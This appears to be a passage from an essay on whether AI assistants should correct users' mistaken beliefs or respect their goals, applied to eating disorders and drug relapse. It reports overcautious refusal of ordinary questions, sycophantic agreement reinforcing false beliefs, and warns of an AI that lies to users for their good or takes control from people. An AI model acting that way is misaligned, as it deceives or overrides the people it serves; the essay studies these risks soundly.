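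Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. If $(P, R)$ explains someone's behaviour, so does $(-P, -R)$, in which she has the opposite values and systematically acts against them. The two explanations are about equally simple, so simplicity cannot distinguish a woman who wants to be thin from one who wants the opposite but consistently acts against that desire. The second case is more plausible than it sounds, since some patients say they want to recover while acting against recovery.

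Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Observation cannot supply these assumptions, but people must already share many of them, because they often agree about what someone else wants.

Their appendix gives an example from poker. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, judging by the cards, that his hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, judging by his confidence, that his hand is stronger. Opposite goals, paired with opposite beliefs, lead to the same call. They point out that one could identify her goal by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, which is the same test that separated A from B.

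### Assuming something about how people err

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) supplies some of the missing assumptions. Its model allows for false beliefs, random error, and a tendency to overvalue rewards that are close in time. Under this last bias, a reward after a delay $d$ counts for only $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value, where $k$ sets the strength of the bias. If $k = 1$ and the delay is in days, a person prefers \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow, because the \$110 is valued at only \$55. But the same person prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, because the two are valued at about \$3.44 and \$3.23. The person therefore plans to wait for the larger sum but takes the smaller one when it becomes available.

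The model compares many combinations of beliefs, values and biases, and calculates how probable each is, given what the person did. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that assumes people choose what they value might predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values.

Their own tests of the model used choices about where to eat lunch. In one, a person took a long route to a vegetarian café. She may have wanted to avoid passing a doughnut shop that would tempt her, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The model treats both explanations as possible. In another test, a person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, because the doughnuts could have been a temptation, and 54% of 50 human judges also thought she preferred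 it.

A probability of 59% is far too low to justify telling someone what she really wants. The diner was imaginary, so nobody could check the answer, and the model's agreement with the judges shows only that it makes assumptions like theirs.

Temptation also makes it harder to tell a false belief from a distorted end. Someone who gives in to the doughnuts may know all about them and still prefer the café overall. If she didn't foresee the temptation, she was wrong about what she would choose, and an assistant could have warned her. If she did foresee it and had no other route, she made no factual mistake.

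In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn people's errors from data instead of assuming them. They still had to assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and either that she is close to rational or that the observer knows what she wants in some of those tasks. In simulations, learning the errors could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network they used to imitate planning introduced inaccuracies that outweighed the benefit.

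An assistant could try something similar by learning how a user reasons about ordinary matters. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. A patient with anorexia may reason well about everything except food, and the assistant would then wrongly infer that she reasons well about food too.

A more promising approach is to ask people to compare possible courses of events. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, someone wants a robot to reach some treasure and prefers that it move left, because she wrongly believes that it will leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. A method that assumes her beliefs are correct will conclude that she values the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each partial route by

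$$\text{reward so far} + \text{reward she expects to follow}.$$

They prove that this can recover her goals even when her expectations are wrong. The proof assumes that a reward function can express her preferences and that she judges each partial route by the future she imagines after it.

If those assumptions held for a patient with anorexia, the method could show whether she wants to be thin for its own sake or for what she thinks thinness will bring, but not whether a disorder produced that wish.

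*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that knowing someone's beliefs is not always enough to identify her values. Suppose she chooses a sealed box that she thinks is equally likely to contain either of two things. Her choices can reveal the average value she places on the two things, but if that average is 5, the first could be worth 10 to her and the second 0, or the reverse.

False beliefs can also show what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whatever rewards lie near it, so her behaviour does not show which reward she prefers. An over-optimistic person heads for the larger reward and so reveals her preference. Similarly, a user who wrongly thinks that losing weight will bring her friends back has told the assistant that she misses them.

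### Asking the user

An assistant can ask, "Would you still want this if you learned you were wrong?" For example, it could ask A and B whether they would continue if the chance of a good result were only 40%. A should say no, and B should say yes.

The assistant first has to find the belief to ask about. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 390 scenarios in which a user's request came from a mistake, such as trying to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. In scenarios about personal preferences, GPT-5.6-Sol's score for identifying the mistaken belief rose from 42 with no earlier conversation to 64 after five turns and 67 after ten. In the real conversations the paper studied, coding agents recognised and adapted to flawed instructions only 19.1% of the time.

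Conversation evidently helps, but none of these requests was clinical. Every scenario in the benchmark also contained a false belief, so a model could score well and still wrongly attribute one to somebody like B.

A's answer to the assistant's question may be unreliable. She may dislike being wrong and so insist that she would still want the drug, or she may immediately give another reason. If she replaces each reason as soon as the assistant refutes it, perhaps her goal didn't depend on any of them, though people often have several reasons for what they want.

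She may also conceal what she thinks. A user who expects an assistant to withhold help has an obvious incentive to lie, although *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that people have no incentive to lie to an AI designed to satisfy their preferences. Under the means-end-only rule, the assistant can say little in reply to "I know the risks and I still want it," so A has as much reason to say it as B.

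Since craving changes how much people value a drug, the same woman might answer like A in the morning and like B at night. The assistant's wording could also affect her answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of users are like A and half are like B. When calm, 30% of the first group and 90% of the second say that they would still want the drug. The probability that someone who says so is like B is then

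$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 75\%.$$

If craving raises the 30% to 80%, the probability falls to about 53%, which is hardly better than a guess.

The assistant would do better to correct the belief first, as a trial would, and then see whether the user still has the goal. If she rejects the correction, the assistant has learned little about the goal. Patients who already know they are thin and still want to lose weight show, without a hypothetical question, that their goal does not depend on a mistaken belief about their size.

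Even a sincere "yes" does not show that an end is distorted. A mountaineer who knows the odds of reaching a summit and values it at 22.5 would choose as B does and give the same answers. The two women differ in how they came to have their values, and each may not know how she came to have hers.

An assistant does not always have to know whether it is talking to A or B. When several sets of values fit the evidence equally well, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) recommends choosing the option that does best in the worst case. Judged by each person's own values, immediate help would leave A worse off by 2 and B better off by 3, while refusal would leave both at zero. If the assistant first states the true probability and then helps whoever still wants to go ahead, A ends at zero and B gains 3. For both, this is at least as good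 as immediate help or refusal.

However, this calculation doesn't account for where B's value of 22.5 comes from. If that value comes from a disorder, the gain of 3 is a poor reason to help her.

### Calling a goal a mistake

An assistant's designer who dislikes B's goal could insist that nobody would value the result at more than 10. At that value, B's choice makes sense only if she believes the probability is 0.9. The designer could then conclude that B holds this belief, though she never said so, and that the assistant may correct it.

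A designer can attribute almost any goal to a false belief. The designer could claim that a woman who enters a convent overestimates how happy she will be there, or that a man who leaves a well-paid job underestimates the risk. The assistant would then appear to respect everyone's goals while challenging the ones the designer disliked.

Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a person's values as putting her in a situation where her behaviour serves those values badly. But if an AI already rates her behaviour as serving her values badly, it can "improve" matters by controlling what she does. They warn that a robot serving human preferences best "would take control away from an irrational human". If the AI is wrong about her values, it will take control to pursue something she does not want.

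Another danger is that an assistant might lie to users for their own good. According to *Position*, an AI trained only to produce good outcomes would learn that falsehoods can be useful, for example because people stick with a treatment when they are overconfident in it. An assistant trained to make users drop harmful goals might learn to tell everyone that they will not enjoy the drug. *Position* would prohibit such lies however much good they did, but would allow an assistant to choose its framing and emphasis as an honest clinician does.

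A designer determined to respect goals can make the opposite mistake and treat A like B. The assistant then helps A because it assumes she has weighed everything, when hearing one number would have changed her mind. For a single user, this may well be the worse error, since the harm can be permanent and B loses little by hearing a fact she already knows. But a designer who relabels goals as errors can influence many users, most of whom will not notice.

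### Requiring a checkable false statement

The best protection against relabelling is for the assistant to correct a user only when it can identify a specific false statement. The user must have made the statement or agreed that she believes it, and the assistant must be able to say what evidence contradicts it. This test rules out correcting B, because she never claimed the probability was 0.9.

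Kanwal and Tran suggest ways to measure such errors. For forecasts, one option is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gives and what happens, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. When the true probability is 0.4, the average scores for A and B are

$$0.4(0.9-1)^2 + 0.6(0.9-0)^2 = 0.49,$$

$$0.4(0.4-1)^2 + 0.6(0.4-0)^2 = 0.24.$$

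The remaining 0.24 is due to chance. Kanwal and Tran count only uncertainty that better information could reduce, so B has made no error even if her evening goes badly. They also advise caution where reliable evidence is limited, as it often is about how a drug will feel to a particular person.

"I am overweight" is a factual claim because measurements can contradict it. "I will be happier when I'm thin" is too vague to check until the user says what she expects to change and when. "Being thin matters more than my health" is not a factual claim, because no measurement could show that it is false.

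The test will miss some real errors, because a patient may expect a catastrophe if she eats and never say so. The assistant can ask her what she expects, since asking does not attribute a belief to her, but repeated questions about one goal could pressure her to give it up.

A designer could also pass the test and still steer users by having the assistant check only the beliefs behind goals the designer dislikes. Every correction would be true, but all would push users in the same direction. To prevent this, the assistant would have to apply the same standard to beliefs that discourage a harmful goal.

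Suppose a former user stays away from a drug partly because she wrongly believes she would no longer enjoy it. Under an even-handed standard, the assistant should correct her. Most people would probably prefer it to keep quiet, and the rule allows this because it permits corrections but doesn't require them. But the reason for keeping quiet is that using the drug would be bad for her, and the rule was supposed to keep that kind of judgement out of the assistant's decisions.

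## What AI assistants do with such requests

Researchers have tested how ordinary AI assistants, which do not follow the means-end-only rule, answer people with eating disorders. Most of the tests measure whether the assistant goes along with a harmful goal, and a few also measure whether it corrects a false belief.

Eating-disorder specialists are growing tired of harmful AI advice that undermines their expertise, according to Omni's *Läkare*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal story. Chatterjee and Rascoe (2026) reported in NPR's *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* that such advice could make patients' conditions worse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI and Eating Disorders* (2023), an early attempt to measure the problem, found that AI tools produced harmful content about eating disorders 41% of the time.

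### Who is asking and what they ask for

In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) wrote 11,712 prompts, each combining a context (what the user says about the situation) with a request. Either part could be neutral or risky. A risky context might disclose an eating disorder or claim that a specialist had already approved the request, and a risky request might ask for a severely restrictive meal plan. They gave the prompts to three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) and used a program to count how often each model refused outright.

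| Context | Request | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Neutral | Risky | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Risky | Neutral | 46% | 94% | 46% |
| Risky | Risky | 70% | 83% | 97% |

The models' responses depended much more on the context than on the request. Users who asked for a restrictive plan and mentioned no disorder nearly always got the plan, while Gemma refused 94% of ordinary questions that came with a risky context, such as whether someone with anorexia can eat butter. A clinician rated every outright refusal as safe, but a woman who is afraid of butter may have a false belief about what it will do to her, and a refusal does not correct it.

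The clinician, an eating-disorder specialist and co-author of the paper, rated 268 replies and judged only 44.7% safe. When context and request were both neutral, about 30% of the advice from Gemma and Llama was unsafe, compared with 4% of Qwen's. Pucci and colleagues say the unsafe share rose to 68.2% in risky contexts. That figure matches Qwen's result when context and request were both risky, where 15 of 22 replies were unsafe. It is a poor summary of the models together, because the unsafe share of advice given in risky contexts ranged from 0% for Gemma to 91% for Qwen.

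Qwen's refusal rates are also hard to reconcile with the clinician's sample. The program counted 70% of its replies to doubly risky prompts as outright refusals, yet all 22 such replies in the sample gave advice. Either the sample was unusual, or the program misclassified cautious replies as refusals and Qwen refused less often than the table suggests.

All three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current assistants, so these results are poor evidence of how one would respond today.

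### Newer models and real questions

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, tested newer and larger open-weight models on 97 questions from an eating-disorder forum. They sent each question to GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 once on its own and 16 times with a short invented profile of the user. Another model, Claude, rated each reply for seven kinds of harm, including general diet advice, encouragement of disordered behaviour, and narrow views of who gets eating disorders.

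Winecoff and Klyman, of the Center for Democracy & Technology and Stanford University, set out the seven categories in *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025). They interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about what could go wrong, but did not measure how often it does.

In Wang and colleagues' scoring, a reply earns $s_k = 2$ points in category $k$ if the risk is low, 1 if it is medium and 0 if it is high. Its safety score is

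$$\frac{1}{14}\sum_{k=1}^{7} s_k.$$

With profiles, GLM averaged 83%, Gemma 80% and Qwen 68%. These averages do not rule out serious danger, because a reply that was highly dangerous in one category and harmless in the other six would still score $12/14 \approx 86\%$. The models almost never refused, and highly risky ratings were about twice as common when the models saw only the question.

When the profile mentioned an eating disorder, average scores rose by 10 to 14 points. But scores fell in the category for narrow views, because the models often failed to challenge the question's misconceptions about what an eating disorder looks like or which experiences count as a real illness. A user who thinks she is not thin enough to be ill has made a factual mistake, and the mistake may make it easier for her to keep losing weight. Knowing about the disorder made the models more careful with advice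 but no better at correcting mistakes like hers, which is almost the opposite of what the means-end-only rule would require.

This finding is less certain than the others. Claude's ratings in that category agreed only moderately with those of a clinician who rated some of the same replies ($\kappa = 0.54$, where 1 is perfect agreement). Across all categories, when the two disagreed, Claude usually rated the risk lower, so the models may be less safe than their scores suggest.

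Body size made the largest difference. Gemma and GLM scored about 15 points higher when the profile gave a low body mass index than when it gave a high one, and Qwen scored 25 points higher. The models seem to have treated a heavier user's wish to lose weight as an ordinary goal. The wide reading might not help such a user either. Someone with atypical anorexia can be starving herself and still be right that doctors' charts class her as overweight, so that belief is not her mistake.

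Current models can recognize eating disorders when asked to. *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.4 with a description of a person with a restrictive eating disorder. ChatGPT identified a definite or possible eating disorder every time when the person's weight was low or average, and 90% of the time when it was higher. In earlier research, the rates for clinicians were 47%, 21% and 16%, respectively. But ChatGPT had a full case description and was asked directly what was wrong. When a user asks how to lose weight faster, the assistant has to notice the problem without being asked about it.

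In May 2026 the company mpathic published tests in which licensed clinicians designed multi-turn conversations and scored the models' replies. Its *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026) reports that every model did worse on eating disorders than on suicide. According to GeekWire, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of harmful behaviour, while GPT-5.2 was often supportive but was also the most likely to give risky information. In one conversation a user casually mentioned a clear sign of disordered eating, and the model called it a "smart mom move". The developers have since replaced these models. AI companies pay mpathic to help improve how their models handle such conversations.

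In Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), Danielle Schlosser, an mpathic co-founder, blames training that makes models tend to agree with the user. The article notes that this becomes a problem when the user's goal is dangerous. Better training might make an ordinary assistant less agreeable, but an assistant that followed the means-end-only rule would still have to accept the goal.

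The models also did not reliably correct mistaken beliefs. In mpathic's separate test on misinformation, they often reinforced questionable beliefs without stating anything false, and this got worse as conversations went on. An assistant could therefore leave both the goal and the mistake behind it unchallenged.

### When a correction does harm

Anthropic (2026) tested its own model Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, on single requests that could reinforce disordered eating. Without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its website, the model gave harmless replies to 95.64% of these requests. It refused none of the harmless questions about nutrition, recovery and body image. Anthropic's requests and grading differ from Pucci's and Wang's, so these figures don't show how much safer Claude is than the open-weight models.

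We can learn more about the rule from what Anthropic counts as a fault. Claude Opus 5, the previous model, tended to quote calorie and body-mass figures when it warned users that they were eating too little. The wide reading allows this, because the model was offering facts against a harmful course. But specialists advise against giving such figures, because a user may treat them as targets and they may reinforce her distorted thinking. Opus 5.5 was less likely to bring up such figures, and the standing instructions on Anthropic's website say that Claude should avoid precise diet figures when a conversation shows signs of disordered eating.

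Correcting these mistakes is harder than it looks because the best evidence against "I am overweight" or "I eat plenty" is often a measurement that the user may be better off not hearing. To decide whether to mention it, the assistant has to judge what would be good for her, as it would with the former drug user who wrongly thinks she would no longer enjoy a drug.

Photographs raise a similar problem, because an assistant that can see a user's body could tell her that she is thin. Opus 5.5 was more likely than Opus 5 to make such judgments, for instance about whether a user's waist was slim enough for modelling. Anthropic considers them undesirable, and its standing instructions made them less common.

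Some clinicians doubt that facts are the right tool. Savannah Erwin, a psychologist whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, said that clinicians avoid "getting into a logical argument with the illogical nature of an eating disorder". If a patient asks why she needs to eat so much, the clinician might remark that she seems unsure how to nourish herself and ask what nourishment means to her. Yet Winecoff and Klyman also report that clinicians routinely help patients reframe distorted thoughts. These practices are compatible if the patient does much of the questioning herself, with a therapist she trusts. An assistant could ask her similar questions without breaking the rule, but it would have less information, because clinicians also rely on a patient's history, tone and body language.

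### Requests about drugs

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, added a test category for requests about illegal and controlled substances. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card, the model failed on more than a quarter of these requests, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 failed on fewer than 5%. The test covers requests that Claude should decline, so it does not show whether a model would treat someone who quit a year ago differently from someone who never stopped. Another Anthropic system card lists mental-health tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating but has no separate heading for addiction.

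A benchmark of mental-health crises by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues includes substance use. According to Wang and colleagues, the benchmark has 2,046 inputs in six categories, and models were weakest when the signs of risk were indirect. A request from someone who wants to use again could easily be indirect, since she may not mention that she ever quit.

Researchers could test how assistants respond to relapse with matched prompts like those Wang and colleagues used. They would send the same request twice, adding in one version that the user had quit a year ago and promised herself not to go back. An assistant that reminded her of the promise would be following the rule, but one that refused only in that version would be judging her goal.

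Some drug advice already follows a harm-reduction approach, which helps people do something risky less dangerously without requiring that they intend to stop. This is close to the narrow reading, but practitioners choose harm reduction because they think it protects the person, and they can do something else when it doesn't. Anthropic found that Opus 5's replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts.

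### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution, which it published in January 2026. Under this constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and care about their long-term wellbeing. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

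The outcome will often be the same as under the means-end-only rule, but the reasoning is different. The constitution requires Claude to do the weighing that the rule forbids, and only gives one side more weight. Claude could therefore help a mountaineer with a dangerous climb and decline to help a starving woman lose weight, even if both fully understood the risks. It would need a reason to treat them differently, and the obvious one is that an illness may be producing her goal.

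The December 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells models not to encourage or enable self-harm, and to take extra care with users under 18 when the subject is disordered eating, body image or dangerous substances. It also forbids models from steering users in pursuit of their own agenda. That last principle is the closest to the rule, but it constrains the model's motives, so a model whose only agenda is a user's safety could decline to help her starve without violating it.

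Both companies thus put some limits on goals directly, so their models can decline a harmful request even when the user has every fact right.

### Chatbots that change people's minds

The best evidence that a chatbot can correct an entrenched belief comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why. Each then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds, and the model responded to the specific evidence that person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. Belief changed much less in the comparison group, who discussed something unrelated with the model.

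The facts themselves seem to have mattered. In a follow-up experiment, the same researchers varied how the model tried to persuade people, and the model lost most of its effect when they told it not to present counterevidence. This gives the wide reading some support, because people often assume that evidence can't persuade conspiracy believers, much as they assume it can't persuade patients with anorexia.

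But a fall of 20% may not change what a person does. Suppose a patient is 90% sure that she is still too large, and a conversation lowers this by a fifth, to 72%. She now thinks there is a 28% chance that she has reached the size she wants. If she needs to be 90% sure before she accepts this, like the patient in the earlier example, she will keep losing weight even though the conversation weakened her false belief.

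Conspiracy beliefs also lack some of the support that beliefs about one's body may have. If Gadsby is right about the body model, a patient's sense of being too large returns many times a day, whereas someone who stops believing that the moon landings were faked has no comparable sensation to revive the belief. Costello and colleagues also mainly measured belief. Their participants reported becoming more willing to ignore or argue with people who promoted the theory, but stating such an intention is hardly comparable to giving up a goal that organizes someone's life.

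In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used it for four weeks while the other half were on a waiting list. Among those at risk of an eating disorder, concerns about weight fell by 19% on average in the Therabot group and by much less in the waiting-list group.

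Therabot did more than correct facts, so the trial cannot show that a change of belief produced the improvement. The trial's measure doesn't show what changed either. Questionnaires about weight concern typically cover fear of gaining weight, feeling fat and how much weight matters compared with other things, so a lower total could mean that a person is less afraid, feels less fat or gives weight less importance. The participants had also volunteered for treatment, so most of them presumably wanted to worry less about their weight, unlike a user who asks an assistant to help her lose more weight.

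The other trial tested Tessa, a chatbot that delivered a prevention programme through prewritten messages. Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use Tessa or to wait. After three months, weight and shape concerns had fallen slightly more in the Tessa group ($d = 0.20$), and the difference was about the same after six months. However, the two groups did not differ in how much their belief that thin is the ideal had weakened.

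The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, later offered Tessa to the public and withdrew it in 2023. Winecoff and Klyman recount that the technology supplier had replaced the prewritten replies with a generative model without the charity's knowledge. Tessa then began giving weight-loss advice to the people it was supposed to protect.

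## The rule applied to five requests

Five hypothetical people each ask an assistant for help. Maya is underweight, believes she is overweight, and wants a stricter diet. Ruth wants the same diet but knows that she is underweight. Tom quit heroin a year ago and plans to use it tonight because he expects it to feel as good as it once did. Leila also quit heroin a year ago and plans to use it tonight, but she expects no pleasure from it. Nina, who has bulimia, wants to lose weight and asks whether a particular method of purging works. (Purging means trying to undo a meal after eating it.) Each has told the assistant all this.

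| Person | What the assistant may correct on the narrow reading | What it may also correct on the wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | Mistakes about which diets work | "I am overweight" |
| Ruth | Mistakes about which diets work | Anything false that she expects from losing more weight |
| Tom | "My body will cope with the drug as it used to" | His forecast of pleasure, if it is wrong |
| Leila | "My body will cope with the drug as it used to" | Other forecasts, such as "the craving will last until I give in" |
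| Nina | "This method works" | Beliefs about her size or about what thinness will bring |

If the goal survives the correction, the assistant helps, because the rule gives it no reason to do anything else.

### Two requests for the same diet

On the narrow reading, the assistant writes the diet for both Maya and Ruth, because both are right that eating less will make them lose weight.

On the wide reading, the assistant may tell Maya that she is underweight by her own measurements. It should not repeat the figures, which she might treat as targets. It could add that a body can feel larger than it is, and ask whether she would still want to lose weight if she turned out to be underweight. If she says yes, it can ask what else she hopes the diet will do.

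Maya will probably not believe it. A text assistant can only tell her, and its word is weak evidence against what she feels. NICE's *Eating disorders* (2017), the guideline for health services in England, advises clinicians to address misconceptions when they first assess a patient, much as the wide reading would allow. It also suggests that they consider sharing the result when they weigh someone with anorexia, so the patient has more than their word to go on.

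Therapists may not argue with the belief much. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Eating Disorders* (Murphy, Straebler and colleagues, 2010) describes an "enhanced" form of this therapy, in which therapists prefer to change what patients do and let their thinking follow. Two of the first steps are regular eating and a weekly weighing that patient and therapist do together. A patient who is sure that regular meals will make her weight shoot up can eat them and see whether it does. An assistant could suggest this to Maya as a test of her forecast, but it could not supervise her, and starving people can become dangerously ill when they start eating more. NICE wants staff who treat them to know the signs.

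Ruth has no false belief about her size, but she may misunderstand what starvation is doing to her. Murphy and colleagues explain that starvation slows how quickly the stomach empties, so patients feel full after eating only a little. Ruth may take that feeling as proof that she has eaten too much. Undereating can also cause low mood, poor concentration and obsessive thinking. If she hopes that losing more weight will make her calmer, the assistant can tell her that it may well do the opposite. It can also tell her that patients who withdraw from other people miss experiences that might have made weight matter less to them. This helps explain why her priorities have lasted, and she can decide what to make of it.

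Suppose Ruth answers that she knew all this and still wants the diet. Even if leaving a goal alone is different from helping with it, the assistant needs a reason to decline her request and not a healthy person's request for a diet. The obvious reason is that Ruth's goal is bad for her, but the rule does not let the assistant consider that. If she had asked for a *safe* way to lose more weight, the assistant could truthfully say that there isn't one, but she asked only for the diet.

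The result is stranger in Maya's case, because the assistant will tell her that she is underweight and then, if she rejects the correction, help her lose weight.

### Two people planning to use again

The narrow reading works better for Tom and Leila, because one mistake about means could kill them. Opioids such as heroin weaken the drive to breathe. Regular users develop some tolerance to this effect, but as *A conceptual model for understanding post-release opioid-related overdose risk* explains, they lose it quickly when they stop. Someone who goes back to their old dose may stop breathing. Tom and Leila might both assume their bodies can still handle that dose, and both readings allow the assistant to correct them.

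Strang, McCambridge and colleagues (2003), in *Loss of tolerance and overdose mortality after inpatient opiate detoxification*, followed 137 patients after a hospital programme to get them off opioids. Three died of an overdose within four months, where earlier data suggested about one such death in a whole year. All three were among the 37 patients who had completed the programme and so had lost their tolerance. None of the 43 who had left while still tolerant died. If overdoses had struck the 137 patients at random, the chance that all three deaths would fall among those 37 would be

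$$\frac{37}{137}\times\frac{36}{136}\times\frac{35}{135} \approx 2\%.$$

Three deaths are very few, and the patients who died during the study were also more likely to have lived alone. But a far larger study fits the same pattern. Borschmann and Kinner's *Rates and causes of death after release from incarceration* combined records of about 1.5 million people released from prison in eight countries. Death rates were highest in the first week, when alcohol and drug poisoning was the leading cause. People leaving prison face many other dangers, but poisoning was the only cause of death whose rate peaked in that week.

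Clinicians routinely give this warning. NICE's guideline on opioid detoxification says staff should explain to patients, before they agree to treatment, that they will lose tolerance and that alcohol or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can make an overdose more likely. *Part 4 supporting opioid detoxification*, a British government guide, gives keyworkers the same advice. But those patients want to stop, and NICE recommends at least six months of support afterwards, whereas Tom means to use within hours. An assistant should tell him that an amount he once managed could now kill him, without suggesting a different amount.

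Tom may already know this. The study *Expected to happen* interviewed people with an opioid addiction who had recently been in jail, and the vast majority named lost tolerance as a major reason for overdoses after release. Many also said that people commonly go back to their old habits anyway. But one thought there was too little awareness of the danger, so the warning will be news to some people, and giving it takes only a sentence.

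The warning might save Tom's life without changing his goal, since he can take it seriously and still use the drug. On the wide reading, the assistant can also question his forecast. It cannot promise that he won't enjoy the drug, but it can remind him that craving is a poor guide to pleasure and that he may want the drug more afterwards than he now expects. If he was planning to use it for only one evening, he might reconsider.

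Most of this is irrelevant to Leila, who doesn't expect to enjoy herself. She might think the craving will torment her until she gives in, and the assistant could tell her that cravings usually come in bursts and pass. If she knows that too and still wants to use, the assistant would help her under the rule, as it would help Tom.

### A question about purging

The narrow reading works best for questions like Nina's, because she is asking only about means. NICE tells clinicians to give some patients who purge this sort of correction, by telling them that what they are doing does not help with weight loss.

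Besides sparing Nina a useless and dangerous habit, the correction may also help her binge less. Murphy and colleagues think that a mistaken belief in purging as weight control helps sustain binge eating, since someone who believes she can undo a binge has less reason to avoid one. If they are right, a false belief about means is helping to sustain one of her symptoms, and an assistant that follows the rule may correct that belief.

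But the correction relies on Nina's fear of gaining weight to discourage another binge, and that fear may instead lead her to look for another method or eat less. Either response would make her illness worse, even though the assistant had told her the truth. On Murphy and colleagues' account, patients mostly binge after breaking strict rules about food, so eating less could bring on more binges.

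How often this happens is unclear. *Purging frequency and number of purging methods as indicators of severity* found that 137 of 261 patients with bulimia used more than one method, and that these patients were more severely ill. So switching or adding methods is plausible, but the study does not show that anyone did so after learning that a method had failed.

Clinicians reduce this danger by giving the fact as part of treatment. In the same recommendation, NICE tells them to advise the patient to cut down gradually and stop. Other recommendations cover medical checks and therapy for the disorder itself. An assistant could say that purging is dangerous and won't do what Nina hopes, and then ask what has been happening with her eating. If she asks what would work better, that is another question about means, so the rule gives the assistant no reason to refuse, but a careful assistant would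 refuse to compare methods at all.

The facts also do not always favour recovery. In *Weight Suppression, Binge Eating, and Purging as Predictors of Weight Gain*, Meule, Dieffenbacher and colleagues (2025) found that patients with bulimia at a German clinic gained some weight on average during treatment, and note that fear of this may keep people from seeking help. If Nina asks whether she might gain weight in treatment, an honest assistant has to say she might. A therapist can admit this and then help her mind it less, but under the rule an assistant cannot try to ease that fear unless it rests on a mistake.

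### A limit on taking part in serious harm

The simplest repair is to add a second rule that the assistant does not help anyone seriously harm themselves. It would still correct Maya's belief about her size and say nothing against her wish to be thin, but it would not write the diet. It would decline to help Tom and Leila plan their evening, but would still warn them about tolerance, because the warning makes harm less likely. Anthropic and OpenAI already set limits of this general kind for their models.

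This repair keeps the means-end-only rule as a rule about what an assistant may say, but drops the claim that the rule is enough by itself. Critics could answer that the repair relies on a hidden judgement about goals, since an assistant that helps with a dangerous climb but not with Ruth's diet must think climbing is a better thing to want.

A partial reply is to consider what happens if each person gets exactly what she wants. A climber reaches the summit and comes home, and is in danger only if something goes wrong, whereas Ruth is closer to death. An assistant can tell these cases apart without knowing why either woman has her goal or whether it is worthwhile. But the distinction puts Tom with the climber, since he too hopes to survive the evening. To decline his request, the assistant would need a limit on how much risk it will help people take, and that limit would have to apply to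 climbers as well. A designer could accept that and set the limit high enough to allow most climbs.

Refusing also has drawbacks. If the assistant only refuses, Maya keeps her false belief and might ask someone less careful. It should therefore decline to provide the diet but continue the conversation.

### Appealing to what the person already wants

Ruth presumably wants things besides thinness. If she mentions that she hopes to go back to university, the assistant can tell her that starvation makes it harder to concentrate, and ask how she sees the two plans fitting together. Even the narrow reading allows this, because the fact concerns the means to a goal she already has, and the assistant is not telling her what to want.

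Motivational interviewing is a form of counselling built on this idea. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it for people with drug and alcohol problems. The counsellor looks for signs that the client has mixed feelings about changing, and helps her explore her own reasons for changing instead of telling her why or how to change.

Motivational interviewing seems to help a little with drugs and alcohol. Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs*, a 2023 review, covers 93 trials with 22,776 people. Compared with no treatment, motivational interviewing reduced substance use by about half a standard deviation immediately afterwards, but by only 0.20 standard deviations at the next follow-up and 0.12 at the following one. It did little or no better than the usual treatment or other active treatments.

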